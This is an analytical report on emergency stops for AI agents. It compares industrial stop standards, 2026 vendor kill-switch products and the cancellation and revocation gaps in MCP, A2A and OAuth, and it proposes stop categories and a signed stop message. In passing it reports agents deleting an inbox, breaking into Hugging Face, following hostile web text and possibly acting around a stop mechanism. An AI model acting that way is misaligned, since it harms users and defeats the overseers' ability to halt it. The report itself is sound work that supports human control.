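TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* compares such a switch to the red button beside a production machine. It places the stop in "a separate control plane outside the model's reasoning loop", meaning software that manages the agent but takes no instructions from it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, borrow the same approach from industrial controls, where the means of halting a process is outside the process itself.

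Such a stop acts at an enforcement point, a component outside the model that can withhold what the agent needs to act. Examples include a gateway that carries all of the agent's requests and the service that issues its credentials.

This kind of stop does not depend on what caused the problem. An agent may have misread its instructions, followed hostile text hidden in a web page, or begun to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. In each case, once someone revokes the agent's password, the mail server rejects its next request. Similarly, the technician in the cell can stop the conveyor without knowing whether a welded contact or a software fault is keeping it running. By contrast, a stop command typed into the agent's chat window works only if the model reads it, interprets it correctly and acts on it.

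Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta AI safety researcher watched an agent delete her inbox before she could stop it. An outside control over the agent's access to the mailbox would have let her interrupt it regardless of what the agent did next, though it would not have restored the messages already deleted.

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, makes a similar argument about a larger incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), Kurtz said Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense", since the agents had only a limited goal. Kurtz sells defences, but his reasoning holds regardless, because people are not in control of an agent if the damage it does depends on which goal it happens to be pursuing.

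OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and that they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The default is therefore to stop, as it is when a PROFIsafe watchdog times out, except that people carry out the stop. OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, a person with a working stop would have had plenty of time to use it. TechTarget recommends a mechanism closer to the watchdog, in which an agent drops into a locked or limited mode when its control plane loses its connection.

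However, an outside stop can block only the actions that pass through it. Revoking an agent's password won't stop it from deleting files on the computer where it runs if those deletions need no further permission. Where a supplier puts the enforcement point therefore affects which actions the stop can block.

### What the 2026 products say they halt

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can terminate an agent, keep it from relaunching on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut off its access to the company network. CrowdStrike's Kurtz said in September, "Governance alone can't stop an agent already in motion." The company argues that agents should be controlled at the endpoint, the laptop or server on which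 they run.

Kurtz's argument depends on a stop at the endpoint, which the product did not yet have at launch. CrowdStrike's announcement says the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway sits in front of a company's AI traffic and applies the company's rules to every call. SiliconANGLE reported at the start of September that the gateway was still in pre-beta.

JetStream Security, a startup, released its own AI Kill Switch in July. It controls agents through entitlements, which are permissions to use a particular model, dataset or tool. JetStream Security's *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026) explains that every call to a model or tool must present a valid entitlement, so once an administrator revokes an agent's entitlement, the agent's next request fails.

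Many agents run on a shared secret key from the model's provider, so a company that revokes the key to stop one agent also stops every other workflow that uses it. JetStream built its product to solve this problem by giving each agent its own revocable permission. JetStream says the same control can also halt many agents or the entire platform.

Okta sells identity services, which verify users and programs and issue them tokens, digital passes that expire after a set time. Okta says in its marketing that its "kill switch" can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens across the enterprise. According to its support article, however, an administrator must disable the agent's record, then the linked application, then the authorization server that issues the tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but those it already holds remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator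 explicitly revokes them. These three separate steps would not meet ISO's requirement of a single human action.

Salesforce's MuleSoft also blocks credentials. Axios reports that its operator can halt anything from one request to a whole company account. The company claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

| Product | Enforcement point | What one stop halts, according to the company | How it starts |
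|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Gateway; endpoint to follow | An agent's execution, relaunch and network access | An authorised administrator triggers it |
| JetStream Security | Entitlement check on each model or tool call | One agent, many agents or the platform | An administrator clicks a switch |
| Okta | Token issuer | An agent's supply of new tokens | An administrator disables three components |
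| MuleSoft, as Axios reports | Credentials | A request, session, agent or company account | An operator gives the order |

Other suppliers put the stop elsewhere. TrustLogix cuts an agent's access to company data, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *TrustLogix Unveils AI Agent Kill Switch to Combat Growing ShadowAI Risks*. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* also lists products from Straiker, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and one from Trust3 AI that can trigger by itself when an agent's security score falls too low. Because no person starts it, Trust3 AI's product is closer, in ISO 13850's terms, to a light curtain than to a red button.

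Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part of stopping agents is "knowing which one to stop, in time". The industrial model partly solves this problem, because one button stops all three machines in the cell and the technician doesn't have to identify the faulty one. An operator facing a dozen agents could likewise stop the whole group and investigate afterwards, though this would also interrupt agents that were working properly. Someone would still have to notice the trouble, and the button would have to reach every agent in the group.

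### Why two stops do not add up to one

Suppose a wholesaler runs a purchasing agent on its own server and protects it with CrowdStrike's product. The agent sends approved invoices to a payment agent, which a software supplier hosts in its cloud. The payment agent enters transfers in the wholesaler's online accounting system, using an Okta token that lasts an hour. It receives a new token at 10:00. Soon afterwards, the purchasing agent begins approving the same invoices repeatedly, and a payment goes out every ten seconds.

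At 10:20 a clerk notices the problem, and the security team triggers CrowdStrike's stop. The purchasing agent halts, but the payment agent already has several hundred approved invoices in its queue. It runs on the supplier's machines, outside the wholesaler's network. CrowdStrike's description of its stop does not cover those machines, so the payments continue.

By 10:25 an Okta administrator has disabled the payment agent's record, its linked application and the authorization server. The agent can't get another token, but the one it holds is valid until 11:00, so it can make another 210 payments in those 35 minutes.

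Both products worked as their makers describe. The administrator could have ended the payments at 10:25 by also revoking the existing token. Someone who understood the whole arrangement could have started with Okta, though the purchasing agent would then have kept approving invoices. But ISO leaves such questions to the designer, not the person at the button. The wholesaler's arrangement has no designer, because neither supplier is responsible for the combination.

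Such gaps are likely wherever one agent delegates work to another. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* states, "Killing the parent does not recall the children."

The wholesaler can't solve the problem by buying more CrowdStrike software, because it has no right to install it on the supplier's machines. The suppliers could connect their products in pairs. CrowdStrike (2026) has done something similar with Anthropic, building its protection into Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products. But ten suppliers form 45 pairs, and each connection needs maintenance whenever either product changes. With a common stop signal, each supplier would need to build only one interface, as with the old wire loop.

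### One set of terms for buyers, insurers and regulators

If an insurer asked the wholesaler and its supplier whether their agents had a kill switch, both could truthfully say yes. The insurer still wouldn't know whether each switch ends a running task or only refuses the next token, how long either takes, or who may restart the agent. Agent stop categories, modeled on the industrial categories 0, 1 and 2 that machine builders already use, would let the insurer ask these questions briefly and compare the answers. Buyers could use the same terms in contracts, and regulators could use them in rules.

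There may be real demand for a way to stop software agents. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports the company's claim that boards, auditors and regulators increasingly ask for proof that a person can halt an AI system. JetStream has an interest in saying so, but several laws do call for some means of stopping AI systems, and a panel in California is considering a kill switch for advanced AI. TechTarget, which does not sell kill switches, finds no overarching design standard for them.

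One attempt at a common format is a text file. KILLSWITCH.md's *The AI Agent Emergency Stop Standard* sets out a convention, published in March 2026 under a free software licence, for a file of that name in the main folder of an agent's code. A developer lists the agent's spending limits, error thresholds and forbidden actions, and the responses when it reaches a limit. The responses have three levels:

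- **Throttle** slows the agent down.
- **Pause** stops it until a person approves further work.
- **Shutdown** halts all activity, saves the agent's state and alerts people.

The convention is one of twelve related conventions. A companion file, TERMINATE.md, covers permanent shutdown, including the withdrawal of credentials, so the closest equivalent of cutting a motor's power is in a different file from the "emergency stop". Most of the triggers are automatic limits, so the scheme is as much a set of protective stops as an emergency stop.

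The specification is hosted on GitHub under the account WellStrategic. AGENTIK.md's *The AI Agent Safety Standard*, the site for the whole family, describes the files as voluntary and lists "founder attribution" as coming soon. Neither site names a company that uses the files or states how many projects include them, so "standard" describes an ambition. KILLSWITCH.md includes a comparison with AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents that spread before OpenAI formally adopted it, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone has adopted KILLSWITCH.md.

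The agent reads the AGENTIK.md file when it starts, but the file cannot stop the agent by itself. A surrounding program could also read the file and enforce its limits, though the convention leaves the method of enforcement to each developer. Like PackML, the convention could supply the vocabulary for an outside stop but cannot replace one.

AEGIS (2026), a draft specification from AEGIS Operations LLC for agents' identities and permissions, comes closer to an industrial stop. Its kill switch takes priority over every other control operation and must take effect across a deployment within 60 seconds. The operator can apply it to one agent, one session, or all the agents acting for a particular person or organisation, which amounts to choosing a span of control. Stopping an agent also ends any authority it has delegated, through the whole chain of delegation. The stopped agent's identity is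 permanently revoked, and the agent can return only with a new one.

The AEGIS draft departs from ISO in one respect. It recommends stricter authorisation for the kill switch, such as confirmation by a senior person, because an attacker could use the switch to shut down legitimate agents. ISO's single-action rule excludes such a confirmation. AEGIS has also left for its next version how a revocation reaches another organisation's systems, which the wholesaler and its supplier would need to know.

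No known proposal expressly applies ISO 13850 or the stop categories of IEC 60204-1 to software agents. The closest is *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications. For applications with high safety needs, it requires a stop function that takes priority over all other functions and stays active until someone resets it by explicit confirmation. These requirements come from ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots. Under the catalogue, restricting the stop to certain people, such as administrators, also requires a detailed justification. The catalogue doesn't divide stops into categories as IEC 60204-1 does.

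Two other works come close to this idea. *Agentic AI Without a Kill Switch Is a Safety Incident Waiting* calls for physical relays and a link to the safety controller when agents run industrial plants. That would put the agent under the plant's existing stop, but would do little to stop an agent that only sends payments. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites both machinery standards to contrast machines with AI agents. An escalator halts when someone presses its button, whereas an agent may "model the stop mechanism and act around it".

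## What a stop category scheme for agents would specify

*The Law of Stop* surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. The machinery standards settle these points for a press or a robot, and the scheme below applies their rules to software agents. The scheme is original to this report, and its times are illustrative.

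The purpose of an industrial emergency stop applies to software agents without change. ISO defines an emergency stop as a function that averts hazards to people and damage to machinery or work in progress. The last part of the definition matters most for agents, because most of them endanger money, data and other people's work.

### The three agent stop categories

In an agent category 0 stop, every enforcement point withdraws the agent's access at once. The credential issuer stops giving it tokens. The gateway refuses its tool calls, even those that carry an unexpired token, and a network control blocks its connections. The stop doesn't wait for the agent to finish anything, so a booking in progress is left incomplete. The agent's program may keep running so that staff can read its logs, much as a drive's electronics stay powered under safe torque off, but it must have no means of acting.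 If the agent can delete files on its own computer, the operating system has to remove that permission or end the program.

An agent category 1 stop gives the agent a declared time limit in which to finish or undo its current step. The agent may not begin any new action after the stop arrives. When the limit expires, the enforcement points withdraw its access as in agent category 0, even if the step is incomplete. Similarly, a drive with the SS1-t function cuts the torque after a fixed time.

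The scheme has to define a "step", or an agent could treat a month's purchasing as one. The operator declares in advance which actions belong together, such as reserving stock and paying for it, and lists the calls that complete or reverse each group. Until the time limit expires, the gateway allows only those calls. A fixed program should make these calls wherever possible, because the fault behind the stop may lie in the AI model. In a stricter version, modelled on drives that monitor the motor's deceleration, the gateway cuts all access as soon as the agent attempts any other call.

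In an agent category 2 stop, the agent keeps its place in the task, along with its memory, credentials and connections. This suits routine pauses, such as waiting for a manager to approve a purchase. It is unfit for emergencies for the same reason as industrial category 2, because the agent still has access and only its own software prevents it from using that access. A gateway could monitor the paused agent and trigger an agent category 0 stop at its first call, which would resemble the monitoring in safe stop 2. But the agent would still hold working credentials during the emergency.

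The designer chooses between agent categories 0 and 1 for each agent before anything goes wrong. Under ISO's clause 4.1.1.6, a person who sees money leaving an account shouldn't have to weigh the effects of stopping the agent. One button might therefore cut off a research agent at once but a payment agent after 20 seconds.

### The stop message

A stop that crosses company boundaries needs a message that every supplier's enforcement points can read. In this scheme, the message has six fields: issuer, scope, category, sequence number, expiry and acknowledgement.

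The issuer field identifies who is ordering the stop and carries a digital signature. A forged stop order could shut down another company's business, and the signature guards against deliberate forgery, which PROFIsafe's address check does not. When one agent hands work to another, it also passes on the key the recipient needs to check later stop messages.

The scope lists which agents and permissions to halt, along with any work the agents have delegated. Each entry has an agent category, which in an emergency can only be 0 or 1. A receiver that can't carry out agent category 1 uses agent category 0 instead. A second message can change an entry from category 1 to category 0, but not the reverse.

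The sequence number rises with every message from the same issuer, so a receiver can detect gaps and repeats. If someone replays an old stop message, the worst result is an unnecessary halt. Replaying an old reset or renewal of permission is more dangerous because it could restart a stopped agent, so the numbering has to cover those messages too.

The expiry field limits only how long a receiver may accept a stop message as new. Once the receiver has accepted it, the stop lasts until a person resets it, because an emergency stop must not end by itself. Without an expiry time, a message stuck in a queue could halt an agent the day after someone had repaired and restarted it.

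The acknowledgement has two parts. The receiver first confirms that the message has arrived. After withdrawing the agent's access, it reports the time and lists any actions that were under way. The issuer repeats the message until every receiver has sent this report, and the person who pressed the button can see which reports are missing.

### A permission that lapses

The scheme also needs a stop that works when the connection fails. Each agent acts under a permission that lasts, say, 30 seconds, and a control service renews it every 10 seconds. If the renewals stop for any reason, the permission runs out and the enforcement points refuse the agent's calls. This applies the PROFIsafe watchdog to access rights. Pressing the stop button also ends the renewals, so an agent that never receives the stop message still loses its access.

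The 30 seconds can't run from the arrival of each renewal, because renewals could arrive later and later, like the network messages in Walter's example. An expiry time inside the permission avoids this only if both companies' clocks agree. A safer method is for the enforcement point to send the control service a random number, accept only a renewal that contains it, and count the 30 seconds from when it sent the number, using only its own clock.

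An operator can now calculate a maximum stop time. Let W be the lifetime of the permission, e the time an enforcement point takes to start refusing calls, and c the time limit for closing a step in agent category 1. The slowest agent category 0 stop occurs when the message gets lost just after a renewal:

T₀ = W + e

The slowest agent category 1 stop occurs when the message arrives just before the permission lapses, because the closing time starts only then:

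T₁ = W + c + e

If W is 30 seconds, c is 20 and e is 1, the operator would declare 31 seconds for agent category 0 and 51 for agent category 1. Both figures are the time until the agent can no longer start anything, so a bank may still be processing a transfer it accepted earlier. Like the response time formula for a machine, the figures hold only if no second failure occurs, such as a gateway that keeps accepting calls after the permission has lapsed.

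The stop message's expiry time has to be longer than W, so that a receiver that reconnects too late to accept the stop has already lost its permission. A shorter W makes every stop faster, but it also makes the agents more dependent on the control service. If W were 30 seconds, a one-minute outage of that service would halt every agent in the company.

### Reset, restart and span of control

The enforcement points, not the agent, maintain the stop, so restarting the agent's program does not clear it. The credential issuer also refuses to issue new tokens until a named person resets the stop. If two people have pressed different buttons that cover the same agent, both stops need a reset. Before the reset, the person reviews the receivers' lists of interrupted actions, which takes the place of inspecting the machine.

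The reset makes the agent eligible for a new permission but doesn't start it. The scheme needs to state this rule explicitly because many cloud platforms automatically relaunch a program that stops unexpectedly. Work can also pile up in a queue. At the wholesaler, several hundred wrongly approved invoices were waiting at the time of the stop, and the payment agent must not pay them after a restart until someone has checked them.

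By default, the span of control covers the agent, its credentials and all the work it has handed on. When the agent hands work to another company, the span there covers only that work, so a buyer can halt its own order but not the supplier's business with other customers. Each operator publishes the spans and maximum stop times in a file that other companies' software can read, much as a maker of factory devices supplies a GSD file.

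Anyone in a position to notice trouble should be able to trigger the stop with one action, without the senior confirmation that AEGIS recommends. One ISO measure against accidental presses, a protective shroud around the button, needs no second step. On a screen, the designer could similarly place the stop control well away from the buttons people use every day.

The table sets each item beside its industrial source. The entries on PROFIsafe follow PROFIBUS & PROFINET International.

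| Item | Requirement for agents | Industrial source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent category 0 | Withdraw credentials, tools and network at once | IEC stop category 0; safe torque off |
| Agent category 1 | Allow only closing calls, then withdraw access | IEC stop category 1; safe stop 1 |
| Agent category 2 | Hold with access kept; never in an emergency | IEC stop category 2; safe stop 2 |
| Start | One action by one person | ISO clause 4.1.1.1 |
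| Issuer | Signed identity | PROFIsafe address, without the signature |
| Scope and declared span | Published list of agents, permissions and delegated work | ISO clause 4.1.2 |
| Category field | Designer's choice of 0 or 1 for each agent | ISO clauses 4.1.1.6 and 4.1.3 |
| Sequence number | Rises with every stop, renewal and reset | PROFIsafe consecutive number |
| Message expiry | Limits acceptance of the message, not the stop | PROFIsafe time limit |
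| Acknowledgement | Confirms arrival, then withdrawal of access | PROFIsafe receipt; flag that a device has reached its safe state |
| Lapsing permission | Access ends unless the control service renews it | PROFIsafe watchdog |
| Latching and reset | Stop holds until a named person resets it | ISO clause 4.1.1.2 |
| No automatic restart | Separate start; review of queued work | ISO clause 4.1.1.2 |
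| Maximum stop time | Published figure for each category | Safety function response time |

### Cancelling a tool call

The protocols that agents already use could support parts of this scheme. Their specifications separate what an implementation must do, what it should do unless it has a good reason not to, and what it may do, but an emergency stop can rely only on the "must" rules.

Two of these protocols can use the message format JSON-RPC, which has no standard way to cancel a request, according to Agent Client Protocol's *Request Cancellation*. Each protocol has its own cancellation rules instead.

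The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent's program, called the client, to a server that offers tools, such as a database or a payment system. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), from the revision of 28 July 2026, makes cancellation optional. Over a web connection, the client cancels a request by closing the response stream, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. Over the local computer's standard input and output, the client must instead send a notice with the request's ID.

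The rules on what the server does next are weaker. It should stop the work, free the resources and send no response. It may ignore the notice if the request is unknown, already finished or "cannot be cancelled". The specification doesn't limit which requests a server can treat as impossible to cancel.

A server that honors cancellation requests may still take some time to stop. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, a guide to the official software kit for the Ruby programming language, explains that the kit does not forcibly end a tool's code. A long-running tool has to check whether the client has cancelled the request.

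The client also gets no acknowledgement. A server that cancels the work should send no response, so the client can't distinguish it from a server that never received the notice and is still working. The client should ignore any result that arrives after a cancellation, so a compliant client discards the evidence that its stop failed.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension to the protocol that longer jobs can use. The server answers a call with a task number, and the client checks on the task at intervals. To cancel, the client sends a separate request, which the server must acknowledge, but "a server is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may remain in its "working" state or run to completion, and the client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it has requested cancellation.

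A server can turn a call into a task only if the client has declared support for tasks, and the server alone decides whether to do so. Once a call becomes a task, closing the stream no longer cancels the work. A client could avoid this by not declaring support, but a server that can handle the job only as a task must then return an error.

Tasks have a lifetime, which is 60 seconds in one sample message. When it runs out, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it, but doesn't have to stop the work, so the lifetime is not a permission that lapses. The server can also set an unlimited lifetime.

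A different change in the July revision would help a stop more. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), every web request must now name its method and tool in a header, so a gateway can decide without opening the message whether to allow the request. The revision also abolished sessions, and each request stands alone. In an agent category 1 stop, a gateway could let through calls that cancel a task or release a payment, and refuse the rest. The headers don't identify the agent, so the gateway would have to recognise it by its credentials.

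### Cancelling work at another agent

MCP covers an agent's tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give work to another. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that more than 150 organisations supported A2A (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every implementation to offer an operation called Cancel Task. The remote agent attempts the cancellation and returns the updated state of the task, so the client receives more information than it does under MCP. However, according to the specification, "success is not guaranteed". The task may already be over, or the remote agent may not support cancellation at that stage.

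Repeating the request does no harm, so a stop issuer can resend it until it gets an answer. A cancelled task accepts no further messages, which latches that task. But the client can immediately open a new task in the same conversation, so the agent isn't latched.

Cancel Task also works on only one task at a time. To stop all its work at a supplier's agent, a buyer must first list the tasks, at most 100 per page, and then cancel each one. For 250 tasks, that takes three listing requests and 250 cancellations. The list includes only tasks the buyer has permission to see. If the supplier's agent has passed some of the work to a third company, the buyer depends on the supplier to cancel it.

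Cutting the connection cancels an ordinary MCP web request, but an A2A task continues because the A2A specification makes the task independent of any stream that reports on it. An agent category 0 stop that isolates only the buyer's agent would therefore leave the supplier's agent working on the order.

A2A offers a convenient place for the missing rules. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which describes its skills and security requirements, and can mark a protocol extension as required. The agent must then return an error to any client that doesn't support that extension. A supplier could use such an extension to publish its span of control and maximum stop time, and to accept work only from clients that can exchange stop messages. The extension would need maintenance as the protocol changes. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) record a move in August from version 0.3.0 to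 version 1.0.0, which was not compatible with the older version.

### Revoking a token

Both protocols can rely on OAuth, a widely used framework for granting programs access to online services. The authorization server issues an access token, which the agent presents with each request, and may also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get the next access token.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a way for a client to cancel a token before it expires. The authorization server must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. Revocation is supposed to take effect immediately, but in the final draft Lodderstedt acknowledged that it might reach some servers later than others. According to the draft, implementers should keep the delay short, but it sets no maximum.

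The delay can last until the token expires. Many access tokens are self-contained. They carry the agent's rights, an expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature, so a service can check them without contacting anyone. API Evangelist (2026) explains that the signature proves who issued the token but doesn't show whether the issuer has since revoked it. To find out, the service needs more recent information, such as a list of revoked tokens.

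The server's reply doesn't reliably confirm that the agent has been stopped, because the server returns the code 200, which normally means success, even for a token it doesn't recognise. AuthHero, an authorization server, also returns 200 but does nothing when the token belongs to a different client, according to AuthHero's *RFC 7009*. An administrator who submitted the wrong token would get the same reply as one who had stopped the agent.

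*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an outside party, such as a security tool, to send the authorization server one request to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. This comes closest to agent category 0 in a single action, and the new login resembles a human reset. However, an agent with a stored password could log in again by itself, so the server would also have to block the agent's account. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard, and this version was set to expire on 29 August 2026.

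Short-lived tokens avoid many of these difficulties. If an access token lasts 60 seconds and the authorization server stops renewing it, the agent loses access within a minute, even at a service that never checks for revocations. This is the nearest existing equivalent of the lapsing permission. But OAuth doesn't require such short lifetimes, and the token in the wholesaler example lasted an hour. Letting a token run out also isn't an agent category 1 stop, because the agent can start new actions until the token expires.

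### Telling other companies about a stop

When an authorization server revokes a token, other companies may need to know at once. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation send security events to another. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it as a final specification in September 2025, along with the *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), which defines events about access. One of these events is "session revoked". The profile covers "robotic users" as well as people, so the event could refer to an agent.

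This event is the closest existing match for the stop message. It names the issuer, the intended receiver and the session. The transmitter can instead specify a combination of user, device and customer account, which gives the event a basic span of control covering every matching session. A unique identifier lets the receiver recognise duplicates, but the published examples contain no sequence number, expiry time or anything like a stop category. In these examples, the transmitter issues the event 168 seconds after the revocation it reports. The times are only sample data, but the event's definition doesn't rule out such a delay.

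The receiver doesn't have to end the session. The profile describes events that receivers can use to "attenuate access", and Identiverse's *CAEP Deep Dive* (2023), a conference presentation, calls these events "non-prescriptive". The framework includes an acknowledgement of delivery, but this doesn't confirm that the receiver has acted.

Rules for compatible products go slightly further. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* requires a receiver that supports session revocation to "respond to" the event, though the definition doesn't specify the response. A product can support only some of the listed events and still count as compatible for those. The foundation's July version, *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), doesn't require support for all of them either.

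| Mechanism | Binding rule | Receiver's choice | Agent category it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP request cancellation | Treat a closed web stream as a cancellation | Whether to stop the work | 1, with a cooperative server |
| MCP task cancellation | Acknowledge the request | Whether and when to stop | 1, with a cooperative server; a task that waits for input resembles 2 |
| A2A Cancel Task | Offer the operation and return the task's state or an error | Whether it can cancel at that stage | 1, with a cooperative agent; a task that waits for input or authorisation resembles 2 |
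| OAuth revocation | Invalidate a revoked token at the authorization server | Whether a service checks for revocation | 0, if every service checks |
| Short-lived OAuth token | Reject the token after it expires | How long tokens last | 0, after the remaining lifetime |
| Shared Signals event | For compatible products that support it, respond to a revoked session | Which response to make | 0, with an agreed response and time limit |

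None of these mechanisms provides a human reset covering every company involved or a published maximum time for the whole stop, so the scheme would have to add both.

### One order, stopped in two ways

Suppose a school's purchasing agent should order 30 laptops at €600 each but orders 300. It sends the order over A2A to a supplier's agent, which takes payment through a payment service over MCP. By the time a clerk notices the mistake and presses the stop button, the supplier's agent has reserved the laptops, and the payment service has set aside €180,000 in the school's account but hasn't transferred it. The supplier's agent is due to request the transfer 4 seconds after the clerk presses the button and to book a courier after 10 seconds.

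The supplier's agent holds a self-contained payment token that lasts 300 seconds and has 240 seconds left. Under the scheme, each agent also needs the 30-second permission. Stop messages take 1 second to arrive, and enforcement points take another second to act. The time limit for closing the order is 20 seconds.

The table's second column shows what could happen today if the school can stop its own agent but the other companies do only what the existing protocols require. The last two columns show the scheme.

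| Seconds after the press | Existing protocols | Agent category 0 | Agent category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | School's gateway blocks its agent; school sends Cancel Task to the supplier | All three organisations refuse further actions on the order | All three refuse everything except the closing calls |
| 4 | Payment service transfers €180,000 | Payment service refuses the transfer | Payment service refuses the transfer |
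| 7 | Supplier's agent continues with the order | Money and laptops remain on hold | Payment service releases the money |
| 9 | Supplier's agent continues with the order | Money and laptops remain on hold | Supplier releases the laptops |
| 10 | Supplier's agent books the courier | Supplier's gateway refuses the booking | Supplier's gateway refuses the booking; all remaining access ends |
| 240 | Payment token expires, unless the agent has already renewed it | Stop remains in force until a person resets it | Stop remains in force until a person resets it |

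With the existing protocols, the school stops its own agent in 2 seconds, but the supplier already has the order. The supplier's agent can reply to the cancellation request and still continue with the order. The school can't revoke the payment token because the token belongs to the supplier. A cooperative supplier might have cancelled the order in time. A payment service that checked for revoked tokens could also have refused the transfer, if someone with the right to revoke the token had done so quickly enough. The scheme would require this cooperation.

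Agent category 0 prevents the transfer but leaves €180,000 and 300 laptops on hold until someone releases them. Agent category 1 releases both, but software at the supplier and the payment service can keep acting for another 8 seconds. If the supplier's stock system were slow, the closing time would expire 21 seconds after someone pressed stop, and the gateway would refuse all further calls a second later. The supplier's report to the school would then list the reservation as unfinished.

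If the stop message to the supplier got lost, the payment service would still refuse the transfer, because it receives its own stop message. The supplier's agent could still book the courier at 10 seconds, but it would lose its access within 31 seconds. Its payment token would then be valid for another 209 seconds, but the agent couldn't pay with it because the payment service also requires a current permission.

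The result would be worse if the message to the payment service got lost and the supplier's gateway also failed to stop its agent. The agent could request the transfer at 4 seconds, well within its 30-second permission. To be sure of preventing the transfer in that case, the school would need a permission that lasted less than about 3 seconds, which its control service would have to renew about every second.

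## The case that a stop button is the wrong model

The clerk in the laptop example noticed the mistake in time, had a button that covered the whole order, and dealt with two companies that had agreed to obey it. Critics of the stop button think that meeting these conditions, rather than building the button, is the hard part of stopping an agent. One of them, the law professor Oren Perez, argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a dangerous system is an institutional practice, and that talk of a "kill switch" misleads lawmakers by presenting that practice as a technical device with two positions.

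### Four questions behind a stop

According to Perez, the rules for any stop have to settle four things: what people can interrupt and with what side effects, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. A stop button provides for only part of the first.

One of his main examples dates from June 2026, when the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The technical means of stopping worked, but the two sides disagreed about the risk and about who should have the last word on safety. The government pointed to a method of getting round the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and already known. Anthropic restored access in stages by 1 July,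 after training a filter that blocked the method.

People also leave working stops unused. Pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach and climb away, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

He sorts stops into four types, each with a typical case:

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
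| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in stages | One train, with effects on others | Parts of the system, while other parts may keep running |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers, drivers and controllers, in different ways | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
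| On what evidence? | A danger anyone can see | Readings beyond set thresholds | Signals that rule books define | Largely the companies' own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Certified experts' and regulators' | Passengers' and staff's | Split between developer, deployer and user |

The types are not a strict ranking, since a plant and a railway are hard to stop for different reasons. Even stopping an escalator involves decisions that engineers can't make alone. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

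### Shutting down a chemical plant

A chemical reactor holds hot, pressurized material partway through a reaction. An operator who cuts the power or closes a valve without regard to that state may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the order of the shutdown and build the safeguards in layers. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If the danger continues and a sensor reading crosses a threshold, a dedicated controller closes the shutdown valves. Relief valves and physical containment handle whatever the shutdown valves don't stop.

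The law also limits who may start a shutdown. US federal rules make qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdowns, and a worker who sees the danger first has only the right to refuse the work. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but left the power to order one with the operator in charge. Experts can also misjudge the danger. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, several alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

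Perez thinks agents also need to be shut down in an orderly way. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

The machinery standards already allow an ordered shutdown, and agent category 1 leaves time for the closing calls. As with a plant's automatic layer, the person who starts the shutdown doesn't need to understand it if engineers have worked out the sequence beforehand.

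ISO's rule that anyone may press the button is harder to transfer to software agents, because it is reasonable only if the designer has made the stop safe at every moment. For example, an operator may not have worked out how to safely interrupt an agent that is moving a hospital's patient records between databases. Until someone has, the safer model is California's division of roles, in which anyone can raise the alarm and a person who knows the system gives the order to stop.

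### Silence as a danger signal

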